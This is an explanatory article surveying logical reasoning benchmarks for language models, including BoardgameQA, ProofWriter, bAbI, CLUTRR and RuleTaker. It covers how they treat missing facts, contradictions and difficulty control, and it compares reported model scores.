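# How logical reasoning benchmarks for language models treat missing facts, contradictions and difficulty

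## What missing facts, contradictions and difficulty control mean in a reasoning test

A logical reasoning benchmark is a set of problems that tests whether a language model can work out what follows from given information. Each problem consists of facts and rules in ordinary language and a question about them, and a scorer compares the model's answer with a stored one. People write some problems by hand, and programs generate others, computing the right answers as they go. Many of the best-known benchmarks give the model all the information it needs and no contradictions. Information outside a test is rarely complete and consistent, so some designers have deliberately left facts out or included conflicting statements.

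*BoardgameQA* (Kazemi, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) compares ten reasoning datasets on three features: contradictory information, incomplete information and automatic control of difficulty. Its table is a useful overview of the field, but each heading covers several different things. A small invented example makes them easier to tell apart.

### One theory, changed three ways

Take these four sentences:

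1. Pavel is a cellist.
2. Every cellist is a musician.
3. Every musician gets into the museum free.
4. Pavel has a red coat.

The question is whether Pavel gets into the museum free.

*ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) calls a set of sentences like this a theory. Sentences 1 and 4 are facts, sentences 2 and 3 are rules, and all four are premises. Premises entail a statement if it must be true whenever all of them are true. These premises entail that Pavel gets in free: he is a cellist, so he is a musician, so he gets in free. That proof applies two rules, so it has a depth of two, or two hops. A question that repeats a stated fact, such as "Is Pavel a cellist?", has depth zero because the model only has to look up the answer. Sentence 4 is a distractor, which Kazemi and colleagues define as a fact or rule that does not appear in the proof and does not change the answer.

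Without sentence 2, nothing connects cellists with musicians, and the right answer depends on a convention. Under the closed-world assumption, whatever the premises do not prove counts as false, so the answer is "no". People read train timetables this way, assuming that a train that isn't listed doesn't run. Under the open-world assumption, a statement that the premises neither prove nor disprove is unknown, so the answer is "unknown". A model that isn't told which convention applies can reason correctly and still be marked wrong. Tafjord and colleagues released a version of their dataset for each convention.

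If we put sentence 2 back and add a fifth sentence, "Nobody with a red coat gets into the museum free," the premises become inconsistent, meaning they cannot all be true together. Sentences 1 to 3 still entail that Pavel gets in free. Sentence 4 is no longer a distractor, because together with the new rule it entails that he does not.

In classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, this theory entails both "yes" and "no", along with every other statement. The premises give "Pavel gets in free", so "Pavel gets in free or the moon is made of cheese" follows, since an "or" statement is true whenever at least one half of it is. But the premises also give "Pavel does not get in free", which rules out the first half, so the moon is made of cheese. The same argument works for any other sentence, and logicians call a logic explosive when contradictory premises entail everything. The result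 also follows from the definition of entailment. A conclusion fails to follow only if there is a possible situation in which the premises all hold and the conclusion does not, and inconsistent premises cannot all hold in any situation.

This matters because many researchers use theorem provers to label or check problems. *Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses one called Vampire. To test whether a conclusion follows, Vampire adds the conclusion's negation to the premises and searches for a contradiction. If the premises already contain a contradiction, the search can succeed whatever the conclusion is. The paper's program therefore tests both a statement and its negation, and returns an error if it can prove both.

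Paraconsistent logics avoid the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) defines them as logics that are not explosive. One motive for them is that databases can contain conflicting entries because of typing mistakes or multiple sources. Benchmark designers must likewise choose a rule for handling contradictions before a question about an inconsistent theory has a right answer.

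The last and simplest change is to drop the red-coat rule, add "Everyone who gets into the museum free receives a map", and make the question whether Pavel receives a map. The answer is "yes", as it was for the original question, but the proof now has three hops. A program can add as many links like this as its author wants.

### What "incomplete" can mean

If sentence 2 is missing, the question is undetermined and the right answer is "unknown". Several datasets include undetermined questions. *Assessing Logical Reasoning Capabilities of Encoder-Only Transformer Models* (2023) explains that a statement in FOLIO, a collection of problems written by people, can be True, False or Unknown. The model must answer Unknown when the premises don't establish whether the statement is true or false.

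But sentence 2 is also common knowledge. Most people who read only the other three sentences would answer "yes" without noticing the gap, and in some benchmarks "yes" is the right answer. *Leap-Of-Thought* (Talmor, Tafjord and colleagues, 2020) tests whether a model agrees that a whale has a belly button. In the explicit version, the model is given the facts that mammals have belly buttons and that a whale is a mammal. The implicit version leaves out the second fact, and the answer stays the same. Any drop in accuracy between the two versions comes from having to supply the missing fact. BoardgameQA contains similar gaps. In one example, a dog is in Montreal, and the relevant rule is about a dog in Canada.

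If the missing sentence is the first one instead, general knowledge will not tell a model what instrument Pavel plays, and the useful response is to ask. Li, Kim and Wang (2025) built problems of this sort in *QuestBench* and defined them exactly. They treat a problem as a set of variables, some constraints that link them, some known values and a target variable. The problem is underspecified if and only if the constraints and known values do not determine the target's value. Their example is Janet, who had some eggs and ate one. The number left is y = x₀ − x₁, and x₁ = 1, but nothing determines x₀. Li and colleagues distinguish such a problem, which has one reading and no answer, from an ambiguous one, which has several readings, each with an answer. They also include only problems that one more value would settle, so that a scorer can tell a good question from a useless one.

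So when a theory is missing a fact, the correct answer may be "unknown", "yes", or a request for information, depending on the benchmark. These answers require different skills, which can conflict. A model that answered "unknown" whenever the written premises were insufficient would do well on the undetermined questions in FOLIO but badly on the implicit problems in Leap-of-Thought, where "unknown" is not one of the labels.

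### What "contradictory" can mean

The red-coat rule conflicts with the rule about musicians, but a museum could rank one above the other. Pavel pays if the red-coat rule has priority and gets in free if the musician rule does. A rule that can be overridden in this way is called defeasible, and BoardgameQA consists of theories with such rules and a stated ranking of them. The textbook example, which Kazemi and colleagues also use, is that birds fly, penguins are birds, and penguins do not fly, with the penguin rule ranked higher. In BoardgameQA, the ranking must settle every conflict that comes up between rules, and the given facts never conflict with one another. Every question therefore has exactly one right answer, and the difficulty lies in finding the conflict and applying the ranking.

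Without the ranking, the premises are plainly inconsistent, and the sensible response is to point that out. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) reports a small experiment on this, using 380 sets of contradictory statements about the relative positions of objects on a fictional map. The model could either infer the relation between two objects or report that the statements were inconsistent. OpenAI's GPT-4o noticed the inconsistency 15% of the time. Two models that reason at length before answering did better, with OpenAI's o4-mini at 98.95% but DeepSeek-R1 at only 58.42%. All of these models are now old, but the experiment is still a good illustration of the task. BoardgameQA never requires a model to report that a contradiction cannot be resolved.

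Premises can also conflict with the world. If sentence 2 is replaced with "No cellist is a musician", the theory is consistent but false. Under the open-world assumption the answer is now "unknown", because nothing in the theory concerns the admission of people who are not musicians. A model that relies on the real-world fact that cellists are musicians will wrongly answer "yes", even though it needed that same fact when sentence 2 was missing.

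In ordinary use, false premises tend to appear in the question itself. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) collected questions from online forums and found that 25% of them contained a false presupposition. "Why do whales lay eggs?" would be such a question. The helpful response corrects the presupposition, which requires outside knowledge.

A "false" answer involves none of these conflicts. Given the original four sentences, the statement "Pavel does not get into the museum free" is false, but nothing is wrong with the premises. The confusion comes from the label "Contradiction" in natural language inference, the older task of deciding whether one text follows from another. According to the survey *Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), the usual labels for this task are Entailment, Contradiction and Neutral, though some datasets use True and False instead. Here "Contradiction"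 means that a statement conflicts with the premises, which may still be consistent with one another.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnosing the First-Order Logical Reasoning Ability Through LogicNLI*, keep the two apart with a pair of tests, one for the statement and one for its negation:

| Do the premises prove the statement? | Do they prove its negation? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Entailment |
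| No | Yes | Contradiction |
| No | No | Neutral |
| Yes | Yes | Paradox |

Only "Paradox" requires inconsistent premises. In classical logic, a theory that proves one statement and its negation proves every statement and its negation, a result called explosion, so "Paradox" would be the right label for any question about that theory. A designer who wants to label some statements about the theory differently has to restrict which proofs count.

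### What a program can turn up

Automatic difficulty control means a generator has a setting that makes new problems harder without extra human writing. The most familiar setting is depth. Tian and colleagues train models on problems of up to five hops, then test them on problems of six to ten hops to see whether their learning carries over to longer proofs.

Another way to control difficulty is to add distractors, which are statements the proof doesn't need. Tian and colleagues keep the relevant sentences of a problem fixed and vary the number of irrelevant ones, so the total runs from 10 to 24 sentences while the proof stays the same. Some distractors are harder to ignore than others. "Every dentist gets into the museum free" is more distracting than a mention of Pavel's red coat, because it has the right conclusion but the wrong condition. Talmor and colleagues make their distractors in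 roughly this way, by swapping one term of a relevant statement, so that a problem about whales and mammals also contains a statement about whether fish have belly buttons.

Kazemi and colleagues also vary the number of conflicts. Their generator adds a conflicting rule with a set probability at each step, and they built versions with that probability at 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A separate setting controls how often a step needs knowledge that the problem does not state.

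Difficulty also depends on the size of the search, because proofs of equal length can differ greatly in how hard they are to find. If ten rules could each lead to free admission and nine of them are dead ends, the proof still takes two steps, but a solver may try many more. Li and colleagues measure search size in four ways: the number of variables, the number of constraints, the depth of a search that works backwards from the target, and the average number of random guesses needed to hit on a right question. With |X| variables, of which s would each settle the problem, that average is (|X| + 1)/(s + 1). Janet's eggs involve three variables and only one of them helps, so the average is 4/2, or two guesses. "Depth" here describes the search for the missing value, so it is not directly comparable with the number of hops in a finished proof.

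These settings are hard to change independently. A longer proof usually needs more premises, which make the text longer. If the designer fixes the number of premises, a longer proof tends to leave fewer distractors. A fall in accuracy at greater depth may therefore have more than one cause.

### Right answers and right proofs

Most benchmarks report label accuracy, the share of questions for which the model gives the right answer. Proof accuracy is the share for which the reasoning it writes down is also right. The two often diverge, at least partly because it is easier to guess the right label from two or three options than the right proof from a great many.

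Tafjord and colleagues measured the accuracy of both answers and proofs on the same questions. An earlier system called PRover answered 99.3% of the depth-five questions correctly but gave a correct proof for only 65.1%. Their own system had the same answer accuracy and gave a correct proof for 86.4%. At depth zero, the two measures hardly differed. Answer accuracy alone would therefore have hidden PRover's difficulty with deeper questions. A proof had to match one of the stored proofs exactly to count as correct, but the dataset stores every possible proof of each answer, so a valid proof that took an unusual route would still have counted.

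Reasoning that language models write in free text is harder to check. Kazemi and colleagues read 50 sampled proofs per model by hand, all from cases where the model had the right label, and found that the proofs were often wrong. Zheng and colleagues automated the check by translating each reasoning step into formal logic and using the prover to test whether the premises entail it and whether the correct steps together establish the answer. This shows whether a correct answer comes with a complete proof and whether any of its steps are wrong. In one example, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o both correctly answer a ProofWriter problem. GPT-4o gives a valid proof, but GPT-3.5-Turbo uses unsupported information twice, contradicts the premises once, and never establishes the conclusion.

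The weak point of this method is the translation. On FOLIO, whose sentences are closer to everyday English, the prover's result for the final conclusion matched the dataset's label in only about 71% of the cases it could process. When the two differ, Zheng and colleagues discard the translation and try again, up to a limit.

*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of that trouble by having the model state each step in a structured form, with the premises it uses and the rule it applies. On FOLIO, a model without the paper's additional training gave the right answer 88.89% of the time, while 38.87% of its steps passed the full check, which covers the named rule as well as the conclusion. The second figure counts single steps, so it does not show how many whole proofs were valid. On a looser test of whether the conclusion followed from the premises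 cited, 64.46% of the steps passed. After training on machine-checked proofs, the share of steps that passed the full check rose by about 21 percentage points and answer accuracy by 2, so measuring answers alone would have missed most of the improvement.

### The comparison in the BoardgameQA paper

The marks that Kazemi and colleagues gave the ten datasets are as follows. The short descriptions are added here for orientation.

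| Dataset | Kind of problem | Contradictory information | Incomplete information | Automatic difficulty control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI 15 | Simple generated deductions | No | No | Yes |
| CLUTRR | Stories about families | No | Partial | Yes |
| FOLIO | Logic problems written by people | No | No | No |
| ProofWriter | Generated facts and rules | No | No | Yes |
| PrOntoQA-OOD | Generated proofs about invented concepts | No | No | Yes |
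| AR-LSAT | Puzzles from a law school entrance exam | No | No | No |
| ENWN | Everyday norms with a missing premise | No | Yes | No |
| Leap-of-Thought | Stated rules plus general knowledge | No | Yes | Partial |
| ConditionalQA | Answers that depend on conditions | Partial | Yes | No |
| BoardgameQA | Conflicting rules with priorities | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Kazemi and colleagues give CLUTRR a partial mark for incomplete information because the model has to supply only a fixed body of knowledge, about kinship. Leap-of-Thought gets one for difficulty control because the depth of its problems is fixed and only distractors make them harder. ConditionalQA gets one for contradiction because the answer can be "yes" under one set of conditions and "no" under another, but the two sets exclude each other. The version of the table published at the NeurIPS conference also includes CREPE and FalseQA, a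 similar dataset of questions with false presuppositions. Both get a partial mark for contradiction because the conflict is with the truth and not with another source of information.

The column on incomplete information counts only withheld premises. FOLIO and ProofWriter are both marked "no", although FOLIO and the open-world version of ProofWriter include questions whose answer is "unknown". This choice is defensible, but a reader who assumed the column covered undetermined questions would misunderstand both datasets.

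The table also omits LogicNLI, which is a larger gap. Kazemi and colleagues describe BoardgameQA as, to the best of their knowledge, the first dataset for multi-hop reasoning with contradictory inputs. But LogicNLI came out two years earlier, and the premises in its "Paradox" problems prove both a statement and its negation, often over several hops. The claim to be first is safer if limited to conflicts that a stated priority resolves.

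## bAbI and CLUTRR: stories generated from a simulated world and from family trees

The two oldest datasets that Kazemi and colleagues compare are bAbI (2015) and CLUTRR (2019). In both, a program creates facts, such as where several people are or how they are related, and then turns some of these facts into a short story.

### A simulated world and 20 tasks

In *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) generated the bAbI stories with a simulator that works like a text adventure game. The simulated world contains people, objects and places, each with properties such as location, size or hunger. People act through commands such as "go", "get", "drop" and "give", and the simulator rules out impossible actions, such as dropping an object they don't have or picking up one that somebody else is holding.

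The program can build a story from just three commands: Joe goes to the playground, Bob goes to the office, and Joe gets the football. A simple grammar turns the commands into English and varies the wording, so "get" may become "picked up", "got", "grabbed" or "took". To answer "Where is the football?", the program looks up the football's location in the simulated world.

bAbI's whole vocabulary is about 150 words, and a task typically uses four people, six places and three objects. Weston and colleagues kept the language this simple so that a failure would have a clear cause. When a system gets a school science question wrong, it may have lacked a fact, misread a pronoun or reasoned badly, and the score doesn't show which. They therefore wrote 20 tasks, each meant to test one skill in the simplest way possible, such as counting, negation, pronouns, time expressions, relative size or finding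 a route. The answer is always a single word or a list of words. A model gets 1,000 training questions per task and passes if it answers at least 95% of 1,000 test questions correctly, a threshold they admit is arbitrary. They considered the tasks a prerequisite for understanding language, so failing one would be informative even though passing all 20 would not prove much.

### Deduction, "maybe" and induction

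The published comparison rates only task 15, "basic deduction". *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* (2025) gives an example with eight statements. Four are about kinds of animal: wolves are afraid of sheep, sheep of cats, mice of sheep, and cats of mice. The other four are about individuals: Emily is a mouse, Gertrude is a sheep, Jessica is a wolf and Winona is a cat. The question is what Gertrude is afraid of. She is a sheep and sheep are afraid of cats, so the answer is "cat". The proof applies one rule, so its depth is one, and the other six statements are distractors. A model that went on to apply the rule about cats would wrongly answer "mouse".

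This theory has no missing facts and no contradictions, so task 15 is correctly marked "no" for both. Other bAbI tasks don't fit these labels as clearly.

In bAbI's task 10, "indefinite knowledge", a story may state that John is in either the classroom or the playground. The right answer to "Is John in the classroom?" is then "maybe", and to "Is John in the office?" it is "no". Borroto, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) give an exact procedure for such questions in *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets*. Their program lists every situation that fits the story, here one with John in the classroom and one with John in the playground. It answers "yes" if the statement holds in all of them, "maybe" if it holds in some but not all, and "no" otherwise.

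So bAbI contained undetermined questions from the beginning, but its "maybe" is narrower than the "unknown" of the open-world assumption because the story has to name the possibilities. The "no" about the office also relies on the unstated fact that a person can't be in two places at once.

Task 16, "basic induction", omits a whole rule. In Weston and colleagues' sample, Lily is a swan, Lily is white, Bernhard is green and Greg is a swan. The question is what colour Greg is, and the right answer is "white". The premises do not entail this, since Greg could be a black swan. The model has to generalise from one white swan to all swans and then apply the rule to Greg. A strictly deductive reasoner would answer "unknown" and fail. General knowledge doesn't help, because swans are grey in some of the other stories.

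Some of these stories also contain conflicting examples. Jahrens and Martinetz (2018), in *Multi-layer Relation Networks*, found that about 6% of the samples in task 16 allow more than one answer. In one, Julius is a green frog, Lily and Brian are gray frogs, and the task is to give the colour of a fourth frog, Greg. The stored answer is "gray", the majority colour, but they report that the stored answer does not always match the majority. *Selection-Inference* (2022) includes a similar case with two white rhinos and a green one, where the system under test chose green for the fourth rhino.

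These premises are consistent, because frogs can come in two colours. However, a reader might induce two conflicting rules from them, "frogs are green" and "frogs are gray", and nothing in the story favours either one.

Many early models did badly on task 16. *Robust and Scalable Differentiable Neural Computer for Question Answering* (2018) reports that several of them got about half the answers wrong, and offers a modified version of the task in which no colour or animal appears twice. A later model, in *A Framework for Inference Inspired by Human Memory Mechanisms* (2023), still had an error rate of 47.9% on task 16, compared with 0.02% on task 15. Ambiguous test questions cannot directly explain an error rate that high, because if they make up 6% of the test, they can add at most six percentage points. Jahrens and Martinetz, whose model scored 97.4%, suspect that the ambiguity instead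 makes the task slow to learn.

### What the bAbI generator can vary

Tasks 1 to 3 require one, two and three supporting facts respectively, which are the statements in the story needed to answer the question. In task 1, Mary travelled to the office, so she is in the office. In task 2, John is in the playground and has picked up the football, so the football is in the playground. In task 3, John picks up an apple, goes to the office, goes to the kitchen and drops the apple there. The question is where the apple was before the kitchen, and the answer, the office, depends on three of those statements.

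This count covers statements, whereas depth counts applications of rules. The story doesn't state the rules. Task 2 depends on the rule that an object is in the same place as the person carrying it, and Weston and colleagues expected models to learn such rules from the training questions. Story length also differs between the tasks. The task 2 story that Jahrens and Martinetz print has four sentences, while their task 3 story has 20, so a model has far more to search through.

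Weston and colleagues released code for generating new questions. Its documentation, *bAbI tasks*, describes settings for the number of steps in task 18 (relative size) and the length of the route in task 19 (path finding). Other settings control how often the stories use pronouns or mention two people in one sentence. Users can also replace the English with symbols, which removes most of the reading but keeps the reasoning. The code is a rewrite of the original, so it can't reproduce the published questions exactly.

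The settings in the documentation are examples and may not be a complete list, but none of them would lengthen the proofs in task 15. The "yes" for automatic difficulty control in the published comparison therefore fits bAbI as a whole better than task 15, the only bAbI task rated there.

### Scores on bAbI

Weston and colleagues found that an LSTM, a neural network that reads a text one word at a time, averaged 49% over the 20 tasks. A memory network, which stores each sentence separately and looks up the relevant ones, averaged 75%, and an extended version averaged 93%. The extended version still failed four tasks: counting, lists, relative position and path finding. It had an advantage over the LSTM because its training data marked the supporting facts for each question. By 2018, Jahrens and Martinetz had trained a single model that passed all 20 tasks without such marks, using about nine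 times as many training questions per task.

Language models renewed interest in the tasks for a while, because they could attempt them without training on thousands of examples. In *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning*, Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a few solved examples of each task. It averaged 80% when it answered directly and 86% with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples also stated the relevant information before the answer. The table shows accuracy in percent on the tasks discussed above and on path finding. The last column is from Borroto and colleagues, who combined Meta's Llama 3.3 with a program that learns logical rules from training questions.

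| Task | LSTM (2015) | Extended memory network (2015) | GPT-3, direct answers (2023) | GPT-3, chain of thought (2023) | Llama 3.3 with learned rules (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one supporting fact | 50 | 100 | 98.4 | 97.3 | 100 |
| 2: two supporting facts | 20 | 100 | 60.8 | 72.2 | Not solved |
| 3: three supporting facts | 20 | 100 | 39.6 | 54.1 | Not solved |
| 10: indefinite knowledge | 44 | 98 | 93.6 | 92.4 | 100 |
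| 15: basic deduction | 21 | 100 | 57.0 | 95.0 | 100 |
| 16: basic induction | 23 | 100 | 90.8 | 97.5 | 100 |
| 19: path finding | 8 | 36 | 21.0 | 28.7 | 100 |

GPT-3's scores on the separate tasks are much more informative than its average. It did well on questions where "maybe" is a possible answer, but its accuracy fell steadily as the number of supporting facts rose. On task 15, it was right only 57% of the time when it answered directly, even though the proof has a single step.

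Yang and colleagues also had GPT-3 translate the sentences into formal facts and used a logic program with hand-written rules to do the reasoning. This combination scored 99.99%, and the only two answers that differed from the dataset's were to ambiguous questions. GPT-3 could evidently read the stories, so its errors came from combining the facts.

In Borroto and colleagues' system, Llama 3.3 also does the translating, but a second program has to learn the rules. The system solved 15 tasks without help and two more, counting and relative position, after the researchers adjusted the learning problem by hand. It failed tasks 2, 3 and 5 because the rule learner had too many candidate rules to search, so those failures are little evidence about Llama's abilities.

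High scores on bAbI are hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues cite earlier criticisms that the same names and a few relations recur in the training and test questions, and that models can solve the tasks without multi-hop reasoning. A model trained on thousands of nearly identical stories may learn only their patterns. CLUTRR addresses this by making the test stories differ from the training stories in controlled ways.

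### How CLUTRR builds a story

*CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019) tests whether a model can work out how two members of an invented family are related when the story doesn't mention their relationship. Its generator works in four steps.

CLUTRR's program first creates a random family. Suppose that Ruth and Omar are married and have two children, Lena and Tom, and that Tom has a daughter, Ida. From marriages and parent–child links like these, the program uses a list of kinship rules to derive the other relationships, such as Ruth being Ida's grandmother and Lena being her aunt. The result is a graph, with people as points and relationships as the lines between them.

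Next, the program picks one relationship as the target. Let's say it picks Ida being Ruth's granddaughter.

It then works backwards from the target to find facts that imply it, which is called backward chaining. A child's child is a grandchild, so the program can replace the target with "Tom is Ruth's son" and "Ida is Tom's daughter". A child's sibling is also a child, so it can replace "Tom is Ruth's son" with "Lena is Ruth's daughter" and "Tom is Lena's brother", which brings the total to three facts. Ordinary backward chaining stops once it has a proof, but this program continues until it has a chosen number of facts, which Sinha and colleagues call k. For k = 4, it could replace "Lena is Ruth's daughter" with "Omar is Ruth's husband" and "Lena is Omar's daughter".

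The last step turns the facts into a story. Sinha and colleagues paid crowd-workers to write short narratives for sets of one, two or three facts. They collected 6,016 and kept the 79% that passed a review by other workers. The program inserts new names into these narratives and joins several together for longer stories. The example with k = 3 might read: "Ruth drove her daughter Lena to the airport. Lena wanted to say goodbye to her brother Tom, who was late because his daughter Ida had lost a shoe." The model gets the story and the names Ruth and Ida, and has to choose their relationship from a fixed list. It doesn't get a written question, since the phrasing might give away the answer.

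Sinha and colleagues call k the number of reasoning steps, and later papers often call it the number of hops. In a 5-hop example from *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), five facts link Kenneth to his grandson Juan. Combining them two at a time means applying a rule four times, so a CLUTRR story with k facts has a depth of k − 1 by the count used for Pavel and the museum.

### The rules that the story leaves out

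The story about Ruth contains every fact a reader needs, but it doesn't state the rules that a child's sibling is a child and a child's child is a grandchild. The model must already have these rules or learn them from training stories. CLUTRR is marked partial for incomplete information because its stories depend on this fixed body of unstated knowledge.

Sinha and colleagues list only 16 rules, which ignore gender. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, counts 62 once the relationships are split into male and female, and trains a small neural network that learns exactly those 62. The partial mark is fair because a program with the full list never has to guess what a story has left out, whereas no such list exists for general knowledge.

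The list would be much longer in some other languages. *Extracting and Following Paths for Robust Relational Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a test of Chinese kinship with more than 500 possible titles, and the correct title can depend on people's ages.

The rules also simplify real families. One rule treats any grandparent of a person's child as that person's parent. If Ben is Anna's son and Clara is Ben's grandmother, the rule makes Clara Anna's mother, but she could also be Anna's mother-in-law. Sinha and colleagues chose their rules to avoid ambiguity and mostly succeeded, but Mohsenvand found nine short test stories from which the benchmark's rules derive two different relationships.

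Yang and colleagues found more serious errors. They again used GPT-3 to extract facts and a logic program to combine them, but this method scored only 68.5% on the plain stories of the original CLUTRR. They traced most of the method's errors to faulty narratives and family trees that made no sense. The same method scored 97% on 100 plain stories from a corrected version of the generator. They tested 400 stories in all, some of which had added facts, and 16 still contained mistakes. In one, Bruno is supposed to be Maryann's uncle, but an added sentence calls him her son. CLUTRR therefore contains some contradictions, but only by accident, so the "no" in the published comparison is right about its design.

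### Three kinds of noise

The sentence about Bruno was one of CLUTRR's noise facts, which the generator can add to a story to test whether a model gets distracted. Sinha and colleagues sort these facts into three kinds by how they connect to the chain of facts that leads to the answer, which in Ruth's story runs from Ruth to Lena to Tom to Ida.

- **Irrelevant facts** branch off from one end of the chain and lead nowhere useful, such as "Ida has a brother, Max."
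- **Supporting facts** leave the chain and rejoin it, providing a second route to the answer. "Omar is Ruth's husband" and "Lena is Omar's daughter" would do this, because they link Ruth to Lena in another way.
- **Disconnected facts** are about other people altogether, such as "Nadia is Boris's sister."

All three are distractors, but they affected models quite differently. The next table gives accuracy in percent on stories with k of 2 and 3. Sinha and colleagues used BERT, a language model from 2018, without changing its weights. In a second version, they added a trainable LSTM on top. The graph network takes the facts behind the story as input instead of the story itself.

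| Noise in the test stories | BERT, trained without noise | BERT with LSTM, trained without noise | Graph network, trained without noise | Graph network, trained with the same noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 67 | 100 | 100 |
| Supporting | 28 | 66 | 24 | 98 |
| Irrelevant | 24 | 55 | 51 | 93 |
| Disconnected | 24 | 50 | 80 | 96 |

Supporting facts lowered the graph network's accuracy the most, even though they are consistent with the answer. They create loops in the graph, and the network had not been trained on graphs with loops. When it was, its accuracy recovered almost completely. The models that read text did not improve consistently when they were trained on noisy stories.

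Some simpler text models did better with extra facts. One LSTM scored 58% on plain stories and 76% on stories with supporting facts. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the additional sentences revealed people's genders, which narrows down the possible answers and can help a model guess even when the proof doesn't need those sentences.

### Longer chains than in training

CLUTRR mainly tests whether a model that has learned from short chains can handle longer ones. Sinha and colleagues trained models on stories with k of 2 and 3, or of 2, 3 and 4, and tested them on every length from 2 to 10. A model that has learned the rules should be able to apply them to longer chains, while one that has memorised common combinations will meet cases it doesn't recognise. They also held out 20% of the written narratives and 10% of the possible combinations of relationships from training, so even a short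 test story could be new in its wording or its logic.

Every model got worse as the chains grew. The graph network was almost perfect on new combinations at k = 3, well ahead of BERT with an LSTM, the best text model. Training on chains of up to four facts helped all of them.

Li and Minervini (2022), in *Differentiable Reasoning over Long Stories*, repeated the test with their own version of the graph network. After training on k of 2 to 4, it scored over 90% at those lengths but only 46% at k = 10. They describe plain BERT as the least accurate model in most of the original tests. Some simple networks that read the facts as a sequence did far better than the graph network, and the best reached 92% at k = 10. It helped that the facts came in the order of the chain, and Li and Minervini warn that these networks are very sensitive to that order.

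Reading was a large part of the difficulty for text models. When Sinha and colleagues used the same, smaller set of narratives in training and testing, the text models became competitive with the graph network. The models still had to handle new combinations of relationships, but no longer had to interpret unfamiliar sentences. So a low score on the standard test doesn't necessarily mean that a model has failed to learn the rules.

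People find the long stories hard too. Crowd-workers got 85% right at k = 2 and 77% at k = 3, but only 48%, 42% and 41% at k = 4, 5 and 6. They had up to 30 minutes per story but used an average of 1 minute 23 seconds. Trained annotators with unlimited time, pen and paper took about six minutes per story and got every one right, which suggests that the crowd-workers mainly lacked patience.

### Recent models on CLUTRR

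Current language models have not trained on a fixed set of short CLUTRR stories, so for them k is simply a measure of difficulty. It is still an effective one. Chen and Ma (2026), in *Reason Popper-ly*, tested five models on chains of 2 to 10 facts and asked them to reason step by step. These are some of their results, as percentages of right answers:

| Method | k = 2–3 | k = 4–5 | k = 6–7 | k = 8–10 |
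|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, a small model | 65.9 | 54.1 | 38.1 | 14.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.8 | 74.2 | 64.9 | 56.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.2 | 78.1 | 68.2 | 59.9 |
| GPT-5.4 extracts the facts, a program combines them | 92.9 | 80.4 | 71.8 | 69.5 |
| GPT-5.4 reasons, a program corrects its steps | 92.6 | 85.3 | 79.6 | 75.1 |

The last two rows help locate the errors. Even when a program combined the facts by rule, which adds no mistakes, about 30% of the answers for the longest stories were wrong. Chen and Ma attribute this mainly to mistakes in extracting the facts and assembling them into a family tree. But GPT-5.4 must also have made mistakes in combining facts, because correcting the steps that broke a kinship rule raised its score on the longest stories by 15 points. Faulty stories may account for some of the remaining errors, probably more at high k, where the generator joins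 more narratives together.

Mohsenvand's results also suggest that reading is the main obstacle. The small network was right on every story with five to ten relationships when it was given the family graphs. When only the text was available, attaching a similar network to a language model with 7 billion parameters raised that model's score from 33.3% to 64.6%. GPT-4o scored between 57.6% and 61.9% on the same test, and the best reasoning model in the comparison scored 73.2%. Since the graphs almost always lead to the stored answers, the lower scores must come from the text, either because models misread it or because it describes the family incorrectly.

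## RuleTaker and ProofWriter: facts and rules with a chosen number of steps

Unlike CLUTRR, where the model has to supply the rules of kinship itself, RuleTaker (2020) states every rule, with a different set for each theory, so the model only has to apply the rules it is given. ProofWriter, released later the same year, reuses RuleTaker's design and adds proofs, an "unknown" label and questions about missing facts.

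### How RuleTaker builds its problems

In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) asked whether a language model could learn to imitate a theorem prover while reading ordinary English. Their generator builds a small theory as a logic program, a list of facts and if–then rules that a computer can run, and then translates it into English.

Half the problems are about people with attributes such as "blue", "rough" or "young". The rest are about animals that also chase, like or eat one another. A theory has up to 16 facts and 9 rules, all random, and half the problems of each type include negation. A rule can refer to only one unnamed person or thing, as in "If someone is young and round then they are kind". This excludes CLUTRR's rule about grandparents, which involves three unnamed people.

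The program then applies the rules to the facts, adds the conclusions to the theory and repeats until nothing new follows. In one of the paper's examples, Bob is big, big people are rough, and all rough people are green. The first round gives "Bob is rough" and the second gives "Bob is green", which has a depth of two. Depth is the length of the longest branch in the shallowest proof. A rule with two conditions may need a separate proof for each, so a proof of depth five can apply more than five rules.

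For each depth from zero to a chosen maximum, the program picks one conclusion as a "true" question and negates another to get a "false" one. It adds an equal number of questions about statements it could not prove, and negates half of them. A theory with maximum depth *d* so yields up to 4(*d* + 1) questions, with equal numbers of true and false answers. Three sentence templates, such as "All … people are …", turn the result into English.

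Clark and colleagues released five sets of 100,000 questions each, named D0, D1, D2, D3 and D5 after their maximum depth. The program generates theories at random and discards those that are too shallow. This is automatic difficulty control, so the "yes" in the published comparison is correct, although depth is the only setting that differs between the sets. All the proofs work by chaining rules together, whereas PrOntoQA-OOD also has other kinds of proof.

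### Theories that would contradict themselves

Random facts and rules can easily conflict. For example, the appendix to the RuleTaker paper includes the rule "If someone is quiet and round then they are not big". A theory with this rule that also described Bob as quiet, round and big would contradict itself. The program discards such theories, and Clark and colleagues leave studying how models handle them to later work.

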